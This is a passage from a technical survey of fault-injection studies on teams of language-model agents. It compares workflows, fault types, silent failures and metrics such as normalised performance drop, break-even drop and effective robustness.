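In 2026, several groups, including Jia, Deng and colleagues (*MAS-FIRE*), published tools for injecting faults into teams of language-model agents. The most detailed evidence on faulty messages comes from an October study by Zhou and colleagues, which covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks. The tasks come from five domains: a shopping site, a site-administration panel (Admin), a Reddit-style forum, bug fixes in real code repositories (SWE-bench), and office work (TheAgentCompany).

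They ran every task with three models and three workflows. Sequential is the chain described earlier, from Planner to Worker to Verifier to a final agent. Flat is the same chain plus one link that carries the Worker's evidence directly to the final agent. In Hierarchical, a Supervisor gives the task to a Worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

A fault can affect the request that tells the Worker what to do, the observation that comes back from a tool or website, or the handoff of finished evidence. The main experiment has one clean condition and six faulted ones. One fault deletes a request. The other five delete the evidence handoff, deliver it after its deadline, replace it with an old version, remove part of it, or corrupt its meaning. With three repetitions, the main experiment has 7 × 100 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 18,900 runs. Smaller experiments supply the remaining runs.

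Every faulted run has a clean counterpart with the same task, workflow, model and repetition number. To check that a fault took effect, Zhou and colleagues compare the message the sender produced with what reached the receiver, or look at the delivery record. Only 2% of their faulted runs failed this check, but the share can be much larger. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the tools that single agents use, and 55 of their 450 faulted runs (12.2%) never encountered one. In one such run, the agent did unit conversions from memory instead of using the tool provided, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Leaving out the 55 runs raises the measured drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. Both figures are useful, since 60% is the drop from working in a faulty environment and 67% is the drop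 when the agent actually encounters a fault.

Zhou and colleagues summarise their pairs with a measure called clean-conditional loss:

clean-conditional loss = (pairs where the clean run succeeds and the faulted run fails) ÷ (pairs where the clean run succeeds)

Suppose a team succeeds in 60 of 100 clean runs, and 45 of those 60 runs fail when repeated with a fault. The loss is 45/60, or 75%. If the other 40 runs also fail when repeated with the fault, the raw failure rate is 85%, but those 40 failures shouldn't be attributed to the fault because the team failed the same tasks without it.

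The measure ignores pairs in which the clean run fails and the faulted run succeeds, so it captures the harm a fault does but not any improvement. It also counts every failure after a clean success as damage from the fault, even though language models can give different results on the same task. If a team solves each task 80% of the time and the two runs are independent, a second clean run would fail on 20% of the tasks solved in the first, so the measure would show a 20% loss with no fault at all. Comparing clean runs with other clean runs would show the size of this baseline loss.

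Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, found that performance and reliability varied substantially between repeated runs of the same team. This variation makes some striking results hard to interpret. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delaying one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, lengthened the whole job by an average of 59 seconds. The median was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must account for most of the average, and some of those may have been slow for reasons unrelated to the delay.

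### The worst fault in one task can be nearly harmless in another

Averaged over all tasks, workflows and models, the faults in Zhou and colleagues look about equally bad. Failure rates range from 73.4% for messages that time out to 85.5% for messages with missing content. These averages hide large differences, partly because two of the three workflows fail almost every time whatever the fault. Within the Flat workflow, the failure rates by task look like this:

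| Task domain | Corrupted meaning | Partial content |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Reddit | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| TheAgentCompany | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| SWE-bench | 3.1% | 100.0% |

The order of the two faults reverses between Shopping and SWE-bench. A paper that tested only corrupted meaning, and only on SWE-bench, would report a team that almost never fails. The same team fails every time when part of the evidence is missing. (Admin was less sensitive to both faults.)

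Part of the explanation is how the study scores success. The workflows for Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany need explicit evidence for the final decision, and a partial message can lack the fields that the scoring rule requires. In one Reddit run, the team gave the right answer but still failed because three evidence fields were missing. So the team may have written working code in some SWE-bench runs despite the 100% failure rate, and a benchmark that scored only the code would probably show less damage. In Shopping, the team may complete its action on the website before the fault changes the evidence for it.

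Scoring can't fully explain the results, because losing part of the handoff was worse than losing all of it. When the whole handoff was missing on SWE-bench, Flat teams still succeeded in 78.9% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, because their extra link delivered the same evidence. When only part of the handoff was missing, they never succeeded, even though the extra link still carried an intact copy. This is probably because a missing message forces the final agent to use the copy, while a partial message looks normal and the Verifier accepts it. A severity scale based on how much of the message is missing would wrongly rank the full loss as the worse fault.

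### It matters which message goes missing

Two tests that each delete one message can have opposite results. In the Admin tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a request, an observation or an evidence handoff, and measured how often the team still succeeded. They counted only tasks that the team had solved in a run without faults, so the baseline success rate is 100%.

| Message lost | Model | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
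|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Request | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Request | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Observation | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Observation | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Observation | Qwen3.8-27B | 35.4% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Evidence | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |
| Evidence | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
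| Evidence | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The Sequential and Hierarchical workflows never succeed when the evidence handoff disappears, while the Flat workflow almost always succeeds. The three are hard to tell apart when an observation disappears instead.

The run records show why. In Admin, the Worker uses its tools in a loop, so it often receives the same table of data again. Of the 110 DeepSeek runs that lost an observation under Sequential or Hierarchical, 82 received a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 did not receive one, and all failed. The loop has ended by the time of the evidence handoff, and none of the 110 matching runs that lost the handoff made another tool call. They could have recovered only through a second route for the existing evidence, which only Flat has.

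The Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany workflows didn't retrieve the evidence again after losing a request or an observation, and none of their matched runs survived either loss. A result such as "the team tolerates a lost observation" may therefore hold for one task but not another, even with the same agents.

Each model's rows in the table cover only the tasks it solved in clean runs, so the table can't be used to compare models directly. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen does worse than the 9-billion one when an observation disappears, but it may have solved harder tasks, which then had more ways to go wrong.

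### Silent failures

Some faults stop a team immediately, with a timeout or a rejected message. Others let the team carry on as if nothing had happened and then fail, which Zhou and colleagues call a silent failure. Silent failures made up 1,722 of 8,335 failures (20.7%). That total covers only about two thirds of the failures in the main experiment, because the other failed runs lacked complete records of whether the team had detected the fault.

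The rate depends heavily on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Partial content | 76.2% |
| Corrupted meaning | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

The rates are highest for faults that leave a normal-looking message, which the receiver has little reason to question.

A success score counts silent and visible failures alike, although they affect users differently. After a timeout, the user knows to try again, while a silent failure delivers a result that looks finished. Among runs with complete records, the failure rate fell from 94.6% under the Sequential workflow to 32.1% under Flat, but the share of runs that failed silently was nearly the same, at 17.6% and 16.6%. Flat mostly removed visible failures, and just over half of the remaining failures were silent.

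Successful runs can also contain errors that the score doesn't show. In a smaller experiment, Flat teams completed every faulted run, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The teams still got the right result because the extra link delivered correct evidence in time.

Faults can also be hard to identify from the logs afterwards. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 controlled runs, with ten types of fault and a no-fault control. Language models asked to diagnose the runs from logs without fault labels often failed to identify the type of fault or where it had happened. Giving them the matching no-fault run helped with some types of fault.

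Protection against one kind of fault also carries over poorly to another. Zhou and colleagues tested two defences on 106 runs that had failed without protection. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 67.9% of the runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again when it was missing or inconsistent rescued the other 32.1%, and neither defence rescued a run that the other did. Lee and colleagues found a similar but less complete separation in StarCraft, where training against one attack often gave little protection against another.

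### Why Flat did so much better

Across all faulted runs in the main experiment, Flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, against 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. The clean-conditional loss for Flat teams was between 36.8% and 61.6%, depending on the model, compared with 96.5% to 97.2% for the other two workflows.

Flat's sixteenfold advantage depends on where the fault strikes, so it doesn't show that flat teams are generally sixteen times as robust. The extra link in Flat carries a copy of the Worker's evidence from before the interceptor touches it, so a fault at the handoff damages one copy and leaves the other intact. Five of the six faults in the main experiment strike at the handoff. Flat succeeded in all 18 runs when the extra link was left alone, but failed in all 18 when Zhou and colleagues extended the fault to every path that carried evidence.

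Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of faults matters. It used five faulted conditions, of which only two affected the evidence handoff. Flat's lead over Sequential was 66.5 percentage points when the handoff disappeared and 42.3 points when its meaning was corrupted, but less than one point in the other three conditions. The average lead across all five was about 22 points, compared with roughly 50 in the main experiment. Both experiments used the same teams, and the main change was the mix of faults.

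Even so, the workflow mattered more than the model. On the same set of faulted runs, switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. Ma and colleagues also found that, in ordinary runs of 12 systems, the architecture often affected cost, speed and accuracy more than the choice of model did.

### A study that favoured hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, seem to have found the opposite. Their study, first posted in 2024, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They tested six existing systems on writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging the quality of text. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by replacing some of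 the lines or sentences in its messages (20% by default) with wrong ones.

Hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance on average, flat ones 10.5% and linear ones 23.7%. This order held for both models and both methods, so it is more certain than the sizes of the drops. The paper's conclusion gives hierarchical drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which can't average 5.5%. One of the linear systems and one of the flat ones only wrote code, the task with the largest drop, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Depending on how Huang and colleagues averaged the results, this may have made hierarchical systems look more robust than they are.

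The two studies use the same words for different designs:

| Label | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or Sequential | A one-way chain of agents | A one-way chain of agents |
| Flat | Agents that all talk to each other in both directions | A one-way chain with an extra link from the Worker to the final agent |
| Hierarchical | A mixture of one-way and two-way links, often with a judge above several agents | A Supervisor with one Worker |

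Other papers use different labels. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), for example, lists layered, centralised and decentralised structures and a shared message pool.

The two results don't conflict, because the systems are designed differently. Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem. In one of their systems, a judge listens to two debaters, so a faulty debater still faces an opponent. The Supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' study has only one Worker and one path for the evidence, so it has nothing to compare the evidence with. In both studies, the design that did best gives the deciding agent a source of information that the fault doesn't affect.

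However, the sources protect against different faults. An extra copy of a message helps when the link fails, but not if the Worker was wrong to begin with, because both copies then contain the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they corrupted an observation before the Worker had produced its evidence, which almost eliminated Flat's lead. Their Flat workflow would probably do badly in Huang and colleagues' test, although neither group tested this.

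The sizes of the losses aren't comparable. A receiver can still use much of a message with a fifth of its lines wrong, and in many of Huang and colleagues' systems the other agents could send the work back for correction, whereas deleting the handoff at the end of a chain leaves nothing to work with. Even within one structure, the size of the loss depends heavily on the checks. Self-collaboration, a linear team that writes code, fell from 76.2% to 40.9% when Huang and colleagues put errors into its messages. It recovered to 73.8% after they told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct messages.

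Some errors even improved performance. One debate system judged text up to 12.1% better when its messages contained errors. In a coding example, the reviewing agent spotted an injected error and asked for a correction, and the new version also fixed a real bug nearby that had gone unnoticed. In three of the six systems, raising the share of wrong lines from 40% to 60% improved the score, probably because the errors became too obvious to miss. Subtle errors of meaning did more harm than syntax errors, which fits the pattern of silent failures.

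### Faults in tools

Agents also receive information from tools, such as a search service or a booking system, and these fail too. Most tests of tool faults use single agents, so they don't measure how errors spread through a team, but they compare more kinds of fault.

Two of these studies seem at first to conflict on whether tool faults matter much. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents scheduling, travel, customer-support and shopping tasks and made 15% to 20% of their tool calls fail. The agents completed 98.75% of the tasks when the only faults were timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% when calls failed for exceeding a rate limit. By contrast, Iannillo and colleagues found that the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

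The difference is probably due mostly to how long the faults last. Gupta's timeouts are temporary, so an agent can try again. Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source tool projects, where most of the problems persisted until someone fixed them. Permanent faults therefore have 91.3% of the weight in their test, and trying again doesn't help. They acknowledge that people are more likely to report lasting problems than brief ones, and call their mixture a stress test for that reason. A paper that reports only that 20% of tool calls failed leaves out how long the failures lasted, which may matter most.

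Gupta has only weak evidence for the conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. Of the 80 test runs for each type of fault, 79 succeeded with the least damaging type and 75 with the most damaging, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues can't settle the question because they used a single mixture of faults and have no separate score for each type.

Tests on teams of language-model agents show how much the choice of score matters. Agents finished about 93% of their runs with faults and 98% without, so the completion rate alone would make the faults look nearly harmless. But task scores fell by between 19%, for unit conversion, and 97%, for a task that needed live data on game trends. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than one with 20 billion, although the data can't rule out a modest difference in either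 direction.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) compare types of fault more clearly. They recorded the responses an agent got from its tools, then replayed the task with one response changed. Each of their five agents was tested on 40 scenarios with visible faults, such as timeouts and permission errors, and 40 in which the tool returned data that was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The agents passed 92% of the visible-fault scenarios and 47.5% of those with bad data.

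Two of the agents, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini, each passed 39 of the 40 visible-fault scenarios. With bad data, DeepSeek passed 29 and GPT-4.1 mini only 15, a difference that could not be predicted from their visible-fault scores. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and describe these findings as a hypothesis. Forty scenarios is a small sample, but a gap of 14 is hard to explain by chance alone.

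Retrying doesn't close this kind of gap. With the weakest agent, retrying raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but the rate for out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whichever defence Mazumder and Lia tried. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw the same split in a chain of arithmetic steps. The agent always recovered from a broken tool, by doing the sum itself, but never from corrupted information left by an earlier step, where retrying only repeated the mistake. Their chain makes recovery from a wrong intermediate number almost impossible by design, so the 0% recovery rate is less informative than it looks. When they presented the same sums as a loan application, with the same fault, recovery from the broken tool fell from 100% to 70%.

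## How should a loss of performance be measured?

The studies so far report losses in several ways. Guo and colleagues counted battles won, Huang and colleagues gave percentages of the original score, and Zhou and colleagues counted failures only on tasks that the team had solved without a fault. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can give different answers about which of two teams is more robust, even when applied to the same scores.

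### The normalised performance drop

Bansal and Gangwani recommend the normalised performance drop (NPD), which is the share of the clean score that a team loses under an impairment:

NPD = (clean score − impaired score) ÷ clean score

In the navigation task, a team that sends each message once reaches 96.7% of its waypoints on a perfect channel and 10.0% when the channel loses 80% of messages. Its NPD is (96.7 − 10.0) ÷ 96.7, or 89.7%. ResilientComm, which sends every message twice, also reaches 96.7% on a perfect channel but reaches 21.9% at 80% loss, so its NPD is 77.4%.

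Other papers use the same formula, or its complement, under different names. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) discusses it as the performance drop rate. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving perception, uses the share of the clean score that a model keeps (1 − NPD) and calls it the resilience score. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, calls that share relative robustness.

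Dividing a loss by the clean score distinguishes a team that loses ten points from 95 from one that loses ten points from 15. Bansal and Gangwani want a fair comparison between methods with different clean scores. *Robust Onion* goes further and describes the ratio as independent of absolute performance, and therefore comparable across models and datasets. The ratio is independent in the arithmetic sense that doubling both scores leaves it unchanged, but the ratios of real models can still be related to how well the models perform. The same paper found a linear relationship between the ratio and absolute performance, with fine-tuned models as the main exceptions.

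### Weak teams have little to lose

A team that never communicates loses no performance when the channel fails, so its NPD is 0% under every message fault. In Bansal and Gangwani's table of average drops at maximum severity, the silent team drops 0.0% and the four communicating methods drop between 41.1% and 42.8%. The silent team also scores 100% for the area under the robustness curve, a summary over all severities. But it reaches only 13 of its 360 waypoints. Bansal and Gangwani call this robustness trivial, and few readers would be misled by it.

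Less extreme cases are easier to miss. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 camera-based detectors, each for a single car, under eight corruptions such as fog, snow and lost frames. The small version of BEVFormer, which uses earlier camera frames as well as the current one, scores 0.479 out of 1 on clean images and keeps 59.1% of that under corruption, or about 0.283. A variant without the earlier frames scores 0.262 on clean images and keeps 76.9% of that, or about 0.202. The variant scores lower on both clean and corrupted images, yet it keeps a larger share of its clean score than any other detector in the study.

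A detector with a poor clean score can also have a poor ratio. Another single-frame detector in the same study had a clean score of 0.160 and kept only 28.2% of it.

Cooperative perception has a milder example. *Diff-KD* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several cooperative detectors under seven corruptions of their laser scans, and averaged the relative drop in performance over the corruptions and two overlap thresholds. On a simulated driving dataset, Where2Comm lost 10.6%, and the same calculation gives 10.9% for another method, DSRC. Where2Comm looks very slightly more robust by this measure, but DSRC is the better choice for bad conditions because its average precision under corruption is higher, at 74.1 compared with 68.6 at the stricter threshold.

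### The equal-bandwidth test

Bansal and Gangwani's check on ResilientComm shows the problem most clearly. ResilientComm sends everything twice, which doubles the bandwidth from 153,600 to 307,200 bits per step, so its advantage over the plain method could come simply from the extra bits. They therefore repeated the navigation test with the same number of bits for both methods. To fit two copies within that limit, they cut each message from 400 numbers to its first 200. Each number stands for one cell of the grid, so the shortened message omits any waypoint in the second half of the grid.

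| Method, at equal bandwidth | Clean | 40% loss | NPD at 40% | 80% loss | NPD at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full message | 96.7% | 55.0% | 43.1% | 10.0% | 89.7% |
| Two half-length messages | 34.2% | 31.9% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 66.7% |

At 40% loss, the doubled method's NPD is less than a sixth of the plain method's, but it reaches only about 115 waypoints, compared with 198 for the plain method. The doubled method barely degrades because it already performs poorly when the channel loses nothing. At 80% loss it is ahead by five waypoints out of 360, which could easily be chance.

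The clean score is only 34.2%, even though the team can see half of its waypoints, because an agent must reach each waypoint before it can move on to the next. If each waypoint has an even chance of being visible and an agent gets stuck at the first invisible one, it reaches an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875 waypoints out of three, or 29%. Agents that find an invisible waypoint by wandering would account for some of the difference.

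The test is a very good example of how NPD goes wrong, but it doesn't show that redundancy is a bad use of bandwidth. Each full message uses 12,800 bits to name one of 400 cells, which needs only nine bits. Compressed-Comm's 4-bit messages carry the waypoint just as well, and two copies of those would fit into a quarter of the budget. They should do about as well as two full copies, which reach 86.1% of the waypoints at 40% loss. The test result therefore reflects the wasteful encoding more than the redundancy.

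### Scores without a true zero

Dividing by the clean score makes sense only if a score of zero means that the team achieved nothing. This is true of win rates and waypoint counts, but often not of the rewards used in MARL.

Suppose a team earns a reward of 100 per episode in the clean condition and 80 under packet loss, so its NPD is 20%. Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 900 to every episode, whatever the agents do. The bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best, and the agents play as before. Their scores become 1,000 and 980, and the NPD becomes 2%.

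The NPD formula gives meaningless values when the clean score is near zero. For example, a team that falls from 1 to −4 has an NPD of 500%. The clean score can also be negative in tasks that penalise collisions or waiting time, and this flips the sign of the NPD. A fall from −100 to −150 gives an NPD of −50%, which looks like an improvement.

The problem is less obvious in tasks where guessing earns points. If an agent has to answer yes or no and both are equally likely to be right, guessing scores 50%. A fall from 90% to 50% has an NPD of only 44%, although the agent now does no better than guessing.

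The result also depends on whether the experimenter counts successes or failures. A team that falls from 99% to 98% success and a team that falls from 60% to 59.4% both have an NPD of 1%, but the first team's failures have doubled while the second team's have risen by 1.5%. For a fleet of delivery robots, where someone has to fetch each robot that fails, the failure count is probably more useful.

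### Gains and losses don't cancel

An impairment occasionally improves a score, as in the debate system that judged text better when its messages contained errors. NPD is a poor measure of such cases because it can't exceed 100% for scores that stay above zero, but has no lower limit. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a drop of 87.5%, and one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8, a drop of −700%. The changes are equal and opposite, yet their average NPD is about −306%, which looks like a fourfold improvement. If the clean score is zero and the impaired score isn't, NPD is undefined, and leaving those cases out can bias the average.

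How much this matters depends on whether scores are averaged before or after the division. Ackerman and colleagues study single questions that a language model gets right or wrong, so clean scores of zero are common. Bansal and Gangwani average the scores over all episodes before they divide, which mostly avoids the problem. For example, suppose a search team finds 8 targets in one clean episode and 2 in another, and finds 4 in each when the channel is bad. The NPDs of the two episodes are 50% and −100%, which average to −25%. But the team found 10 targets in the clean condition and 8 in the impaired one, so the sensible figure is a loss of 20%.

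Averaging first has a cost of its own, because it hides changes that go in both directions. Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the drop with a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions, Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √(impaired score) − 2 arcsin √(clean score)

Dividing *h* by π puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −0.5, and the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores +0.5. In one experiment, rewording factual questions for Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, lowered its accuracy from 37% to 34%. The average change on this scale was −0.03, but it was 0.15 when the signs were ignored, so the rewording changed many more answers than the small drop in accuracy suggests. An experimenter who runs the clean and impaired tests with the same random seeds can check for changes that cancel out in the average by counting the episodes that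 got worse and those that got better.

Cohen's *h* works only for proportions, so it can't be used for rewards. It also doesn't solve the problem of weak teams. In the equal-bandwidth test at 40% loss, the π-scaled version of *h* is −0.02 for the doubled method and −0.35 for the plain method, so the doubled method again looks far more robust.

### The break-even drop

Knowing that a team lost 30% of its score doesn't reveal whether its agents would have done better to ignore each other. For that, the impaired score has to be compared with the no-communication baseline. The two are equal when the NPD reaches

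break-even drop = 1 − (no-communication baseline ÷ clean score)

A smaller NPD means that the messages still help, while a larger one means that the agents would do better without them.

| Task in AgentComm-Bench | Clean, with messages | No communication | Break-even drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 96.7 | 3.6 | 96.3% |
| Search | 26.8 | 20.7 | 22.8% |
| Perception | 95.8 | 95.8 | 0% |

In navigation, the plain method's drop at 80% message loss is 89.7%, which is below the break-even drop of 96.3%, so the messages are still worth having. At zero bandwidth, the NPD is exactly 96.3%, as expected when no message arrives.

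In search, the plain method has an average NPD of 31.5% across the six impairments at maximum severity. That is above the break-even drop of 22.8%, so communication did harm on average. The team found about 18.4% of the targets and would have found 20.7% without communicating. In navigation, the average NPD is 68.4%, but the messages still helped somewhat on average. A reader who saw only the NPDs would wrongly conclude that search copes with bad channels much better than navigation.

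The search average should be read with care because most of the harm comes from one impairment. Stale memory has an NPD of 67.7%, so the team finds about 52 of 600 targets, while a silent team finds 124. Presumably the agents keep acting on old zone assignments and search the same cells again, whereas silent agents wander. The other five impairments average about 24%, close to the break-even drop of 22.8%. That break-even drop is an estimate from 600 targets per condition, and its standard error is roughly eight percentage points if targets are treated as independent. This is small enough for the stale memory result to be convincing, but too large to tell whether impairments with drops close to 22.8% are worse than silence.

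In perception, any loss means that communication did harm. Under stale memory and conflicting evidence, the F1 score falls from 95.8 to 14.0 because false detections from teammates fill the merged map, even though each agent's own detections were fine. Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops agents from using messages when the channel is bad. A perfect circuit breaker would keep an agent from ever falling below the baseline. But the damage here comes from wrong content, which, as noted earlier, is hard to detect in a normal-looking message.

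### The baseline has to face the same impairment

Lost messages don't affect a team that never communicates, but an impairment to the agents' sensors, such as fog, lowers that team's performance too. A no-communication baseline measured without the impairment then gives the wrong break-even point.

Lyu and colleagues provide the figures to check this, because they tested a car without any partners under every corruption. On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded by real vehicles and roadside units, the lone car's average precision at the looser overlap threshold is 66.1 on clean data and 58.8 under motion blur. These are the results for three cooperative methods:

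| Method | Clean | Motion blur | NPD | Break-even, clean baseline | Break-even, blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 71.3 | 62.1 | 12.8% | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| ERMVP | 67.6 | 55.8 | 17.4% | 2.2% | 13.0% |
| Diff-KD | 78.3 | 70.2 | 10.3% | 15.5% | 24.8% |

With the clean baseline, V2X-ViT appears to have passed break-even, as if cooperating had made the car worse off. The lone car has the same blurred sensors, however, and V2X-ViT beats it by 3.3 points. ERMVP really is worse than driving alone in this condition, by 3.0 points. (Diff-KD, which Lyu and colleagues designed, is ahead whichever baseline is used.)

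The baseline also depends on how the silent agents were trained. Agents that trained with messages and then lost them show the effect of a sudden communication failure. To find out whether the team needed messages at all, a paper needs a baseline of agents that learned to work without them. These agents probably do better than those that lost their messages, which would give a lower break-even drop.

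### How much of the benefit survives

The no-communication baseline also gives a more informative percentage than NPD, the share of the gain from cooperating that a team keeps:

gain retained = (impaired score − baseline) ÷ (clean score − baseline)

For navigation at 80% message loss, the plain method keeps (10.0 − 3.6) ÷ (96.7 − 3.6) = 6.9% of the gain, and the doubled method keeps (21.9 − 3.6) ÷ 93.1 = 19.7%. A value of 100% means that the impairment did nothing, 0% means that the team is at break-even, and a negative value means that the messages did harm. When the impairment leaves the baseline unchanged, the two measures are connected by a simple formula:

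gain retained = 1 − (NPD ÷ break-even drop)

The same NPD can therefore be a small or a large share of what a team gains from communicating. In the StarCraft battles from Hu and colleagues, the break-even drop is 89.5% on corridor, where units depend on their messages, and 23.8% on 3s_vs_3z, where they can mostly win alone. If a bad channel caused an NPD of 20% on both, the corridor team would keep 78% of its gain from communicating and the 3s_vs_3z team would keep 16%.

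Gain retained also works for rewards that have no true zero. A constant added to every score cancels out in both subtractions, and rewards can be negative as long as communication helps in the clean condition. If the impairment also affects the silent team, the baseline subtracted from each score should come from the same condition as that score. Under motion blur, V2X-ViT then retains (62.14 − 58.83) ÷ (71.28 − 66.13), or 64% of its gain. Subtracting the clean baseline from both scores would give −77%.

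The measure becomes unstable when cooperation brings little benefit. In the search task, the gain from cooperation is 6.1 points, so a one-point error in the impaired score changes the result by 16 percentage points. In perception, the gain is zero, so the formula is undefined.

Measuring the share of its own clean gain that each method keeps does not solve the equal-bandwidth problem either. At 40% loss, the doubled method with half-length messages keeps 92.5% of its gain and the plain method keeps 55.2%. Dividing both methods' gains at 40% loss by the same number, the 93.1 points that full messages add on a perfect channel, solves this. The doubled method then delivers 30.4% and the plain method 55.2%.

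### Comparing a system with other systems

Several other measures use a different system as the yardstick. Most come from image recognition, where researchers have argued about these questions for longer.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers under 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Some corruptions are much harder than others, and fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To allow for this, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

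corruption error = sum of the system's error rates ÷ sum of the reference's error rates

A value below 100% means fewer errors than AlexNet under that corruption. A second version subtracts each network's clean error rate from every term first, so that it compares how much the two networks got worse:

relative corruption error = sum of the system's increases in error ÷ sum of the reference's increases in error

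The two versions gave different results for several years of progress. ResNet-50, a later network, had an average corruption error of 76.7%, clearly better than AlexNet's. The relative version showed hardly any improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family, and perhaps a slight decline. The later networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. Both results are correct, but a designer who only wants fewer errors in fog can ignore the relative one.

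Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do as the reference. For a single corruption that's right, because dividing every system by the same number can't change their order. It can change the order of the averages over several corruptions. Take two teams with these error rates:

| | Message loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20% | 40% |
| Team B | 40% | 25% |

The choice of reference in effect determines how much each impairment counts. If the reference has errors of 50% in both conditions, team A's errors average 60% of the reference's and team B's average 65%, so A wins. If the reference has errors of 80% under message loss and 40% under delay, A averages 62.5% and B about 56%, so B wins.

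The choice of reference also affects how large a loss looks. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy image classifiers lose when they are trained to resist attacks. For the same classifiers on one dataset, the average loss was 17.5 percentage points relative to an ordinary classifier of the same design and 24.3 points relative to the median of published results.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a different objection. Consider one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a harder set of images, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the harder images, but it was ahead before, so its lead may have nothing to do with robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better on the hard images than its ordinary accuracy would predict:

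effective robustness = impaired score − the score expected from the clean score

To find the expected score, they plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy on the harder images for 78 standard models and fitted a line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. But a change to a model can raise its effective robustness while lowering both of its scores, which helps nobody. They add a second measure for this:

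relative robustness = impaired score with the change − impaired score without it

Relative robustness here is a different quantity from the relative robustness in *Robust Onion*. A useful change should raise both effective and relative robustness. On one test that used neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 percentage points, but the average relative robustness for versions of ResNet-50 was −8.5 points. On average, the models were more accurate on this test than their clean accuracy predicted, but less accurate than the models they came from.

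Effective robustness would suit cooperative systems well, but measuring it requires many of them. Taori and colleagues had 204 models, while a typical paper on cooperative agents compares perhaps five methods, which is too few to fit a trustworthy line. Li and colleagues' 3,060 trained teams would be enough, though their results suggest that the line would work best under mild disturbances. Under severe ones, the clean score predicts little, so a team could land well above or below the line by chance.

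### Scaling by an untrained team

Li and colleagues used three methods to combine rewards from 18 tasks with unrelated scales. For their correlations, they used z-scores, subtracting the task's average from each reward and dividing the result by the task's standard deviation. This puts all tasks on one scale, but the average and standard deviation come from every model in the study, including untrained ones. Adding a batch of poor models would change every team's z-score, so z-scores from different papers aren't comparable.

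To compare training settings, they used an untrained model as the zero point:

scaled reward = (reward with the new setting − untrained reward) ÷ (default reward − untrained reward)

Here 0 means no better than an untrained team and 1 means as good as under the default settings. The third method replaces the untrained reward in the numerator with the default reward, which subtracts 1 from the result and turns it into a percentage change.

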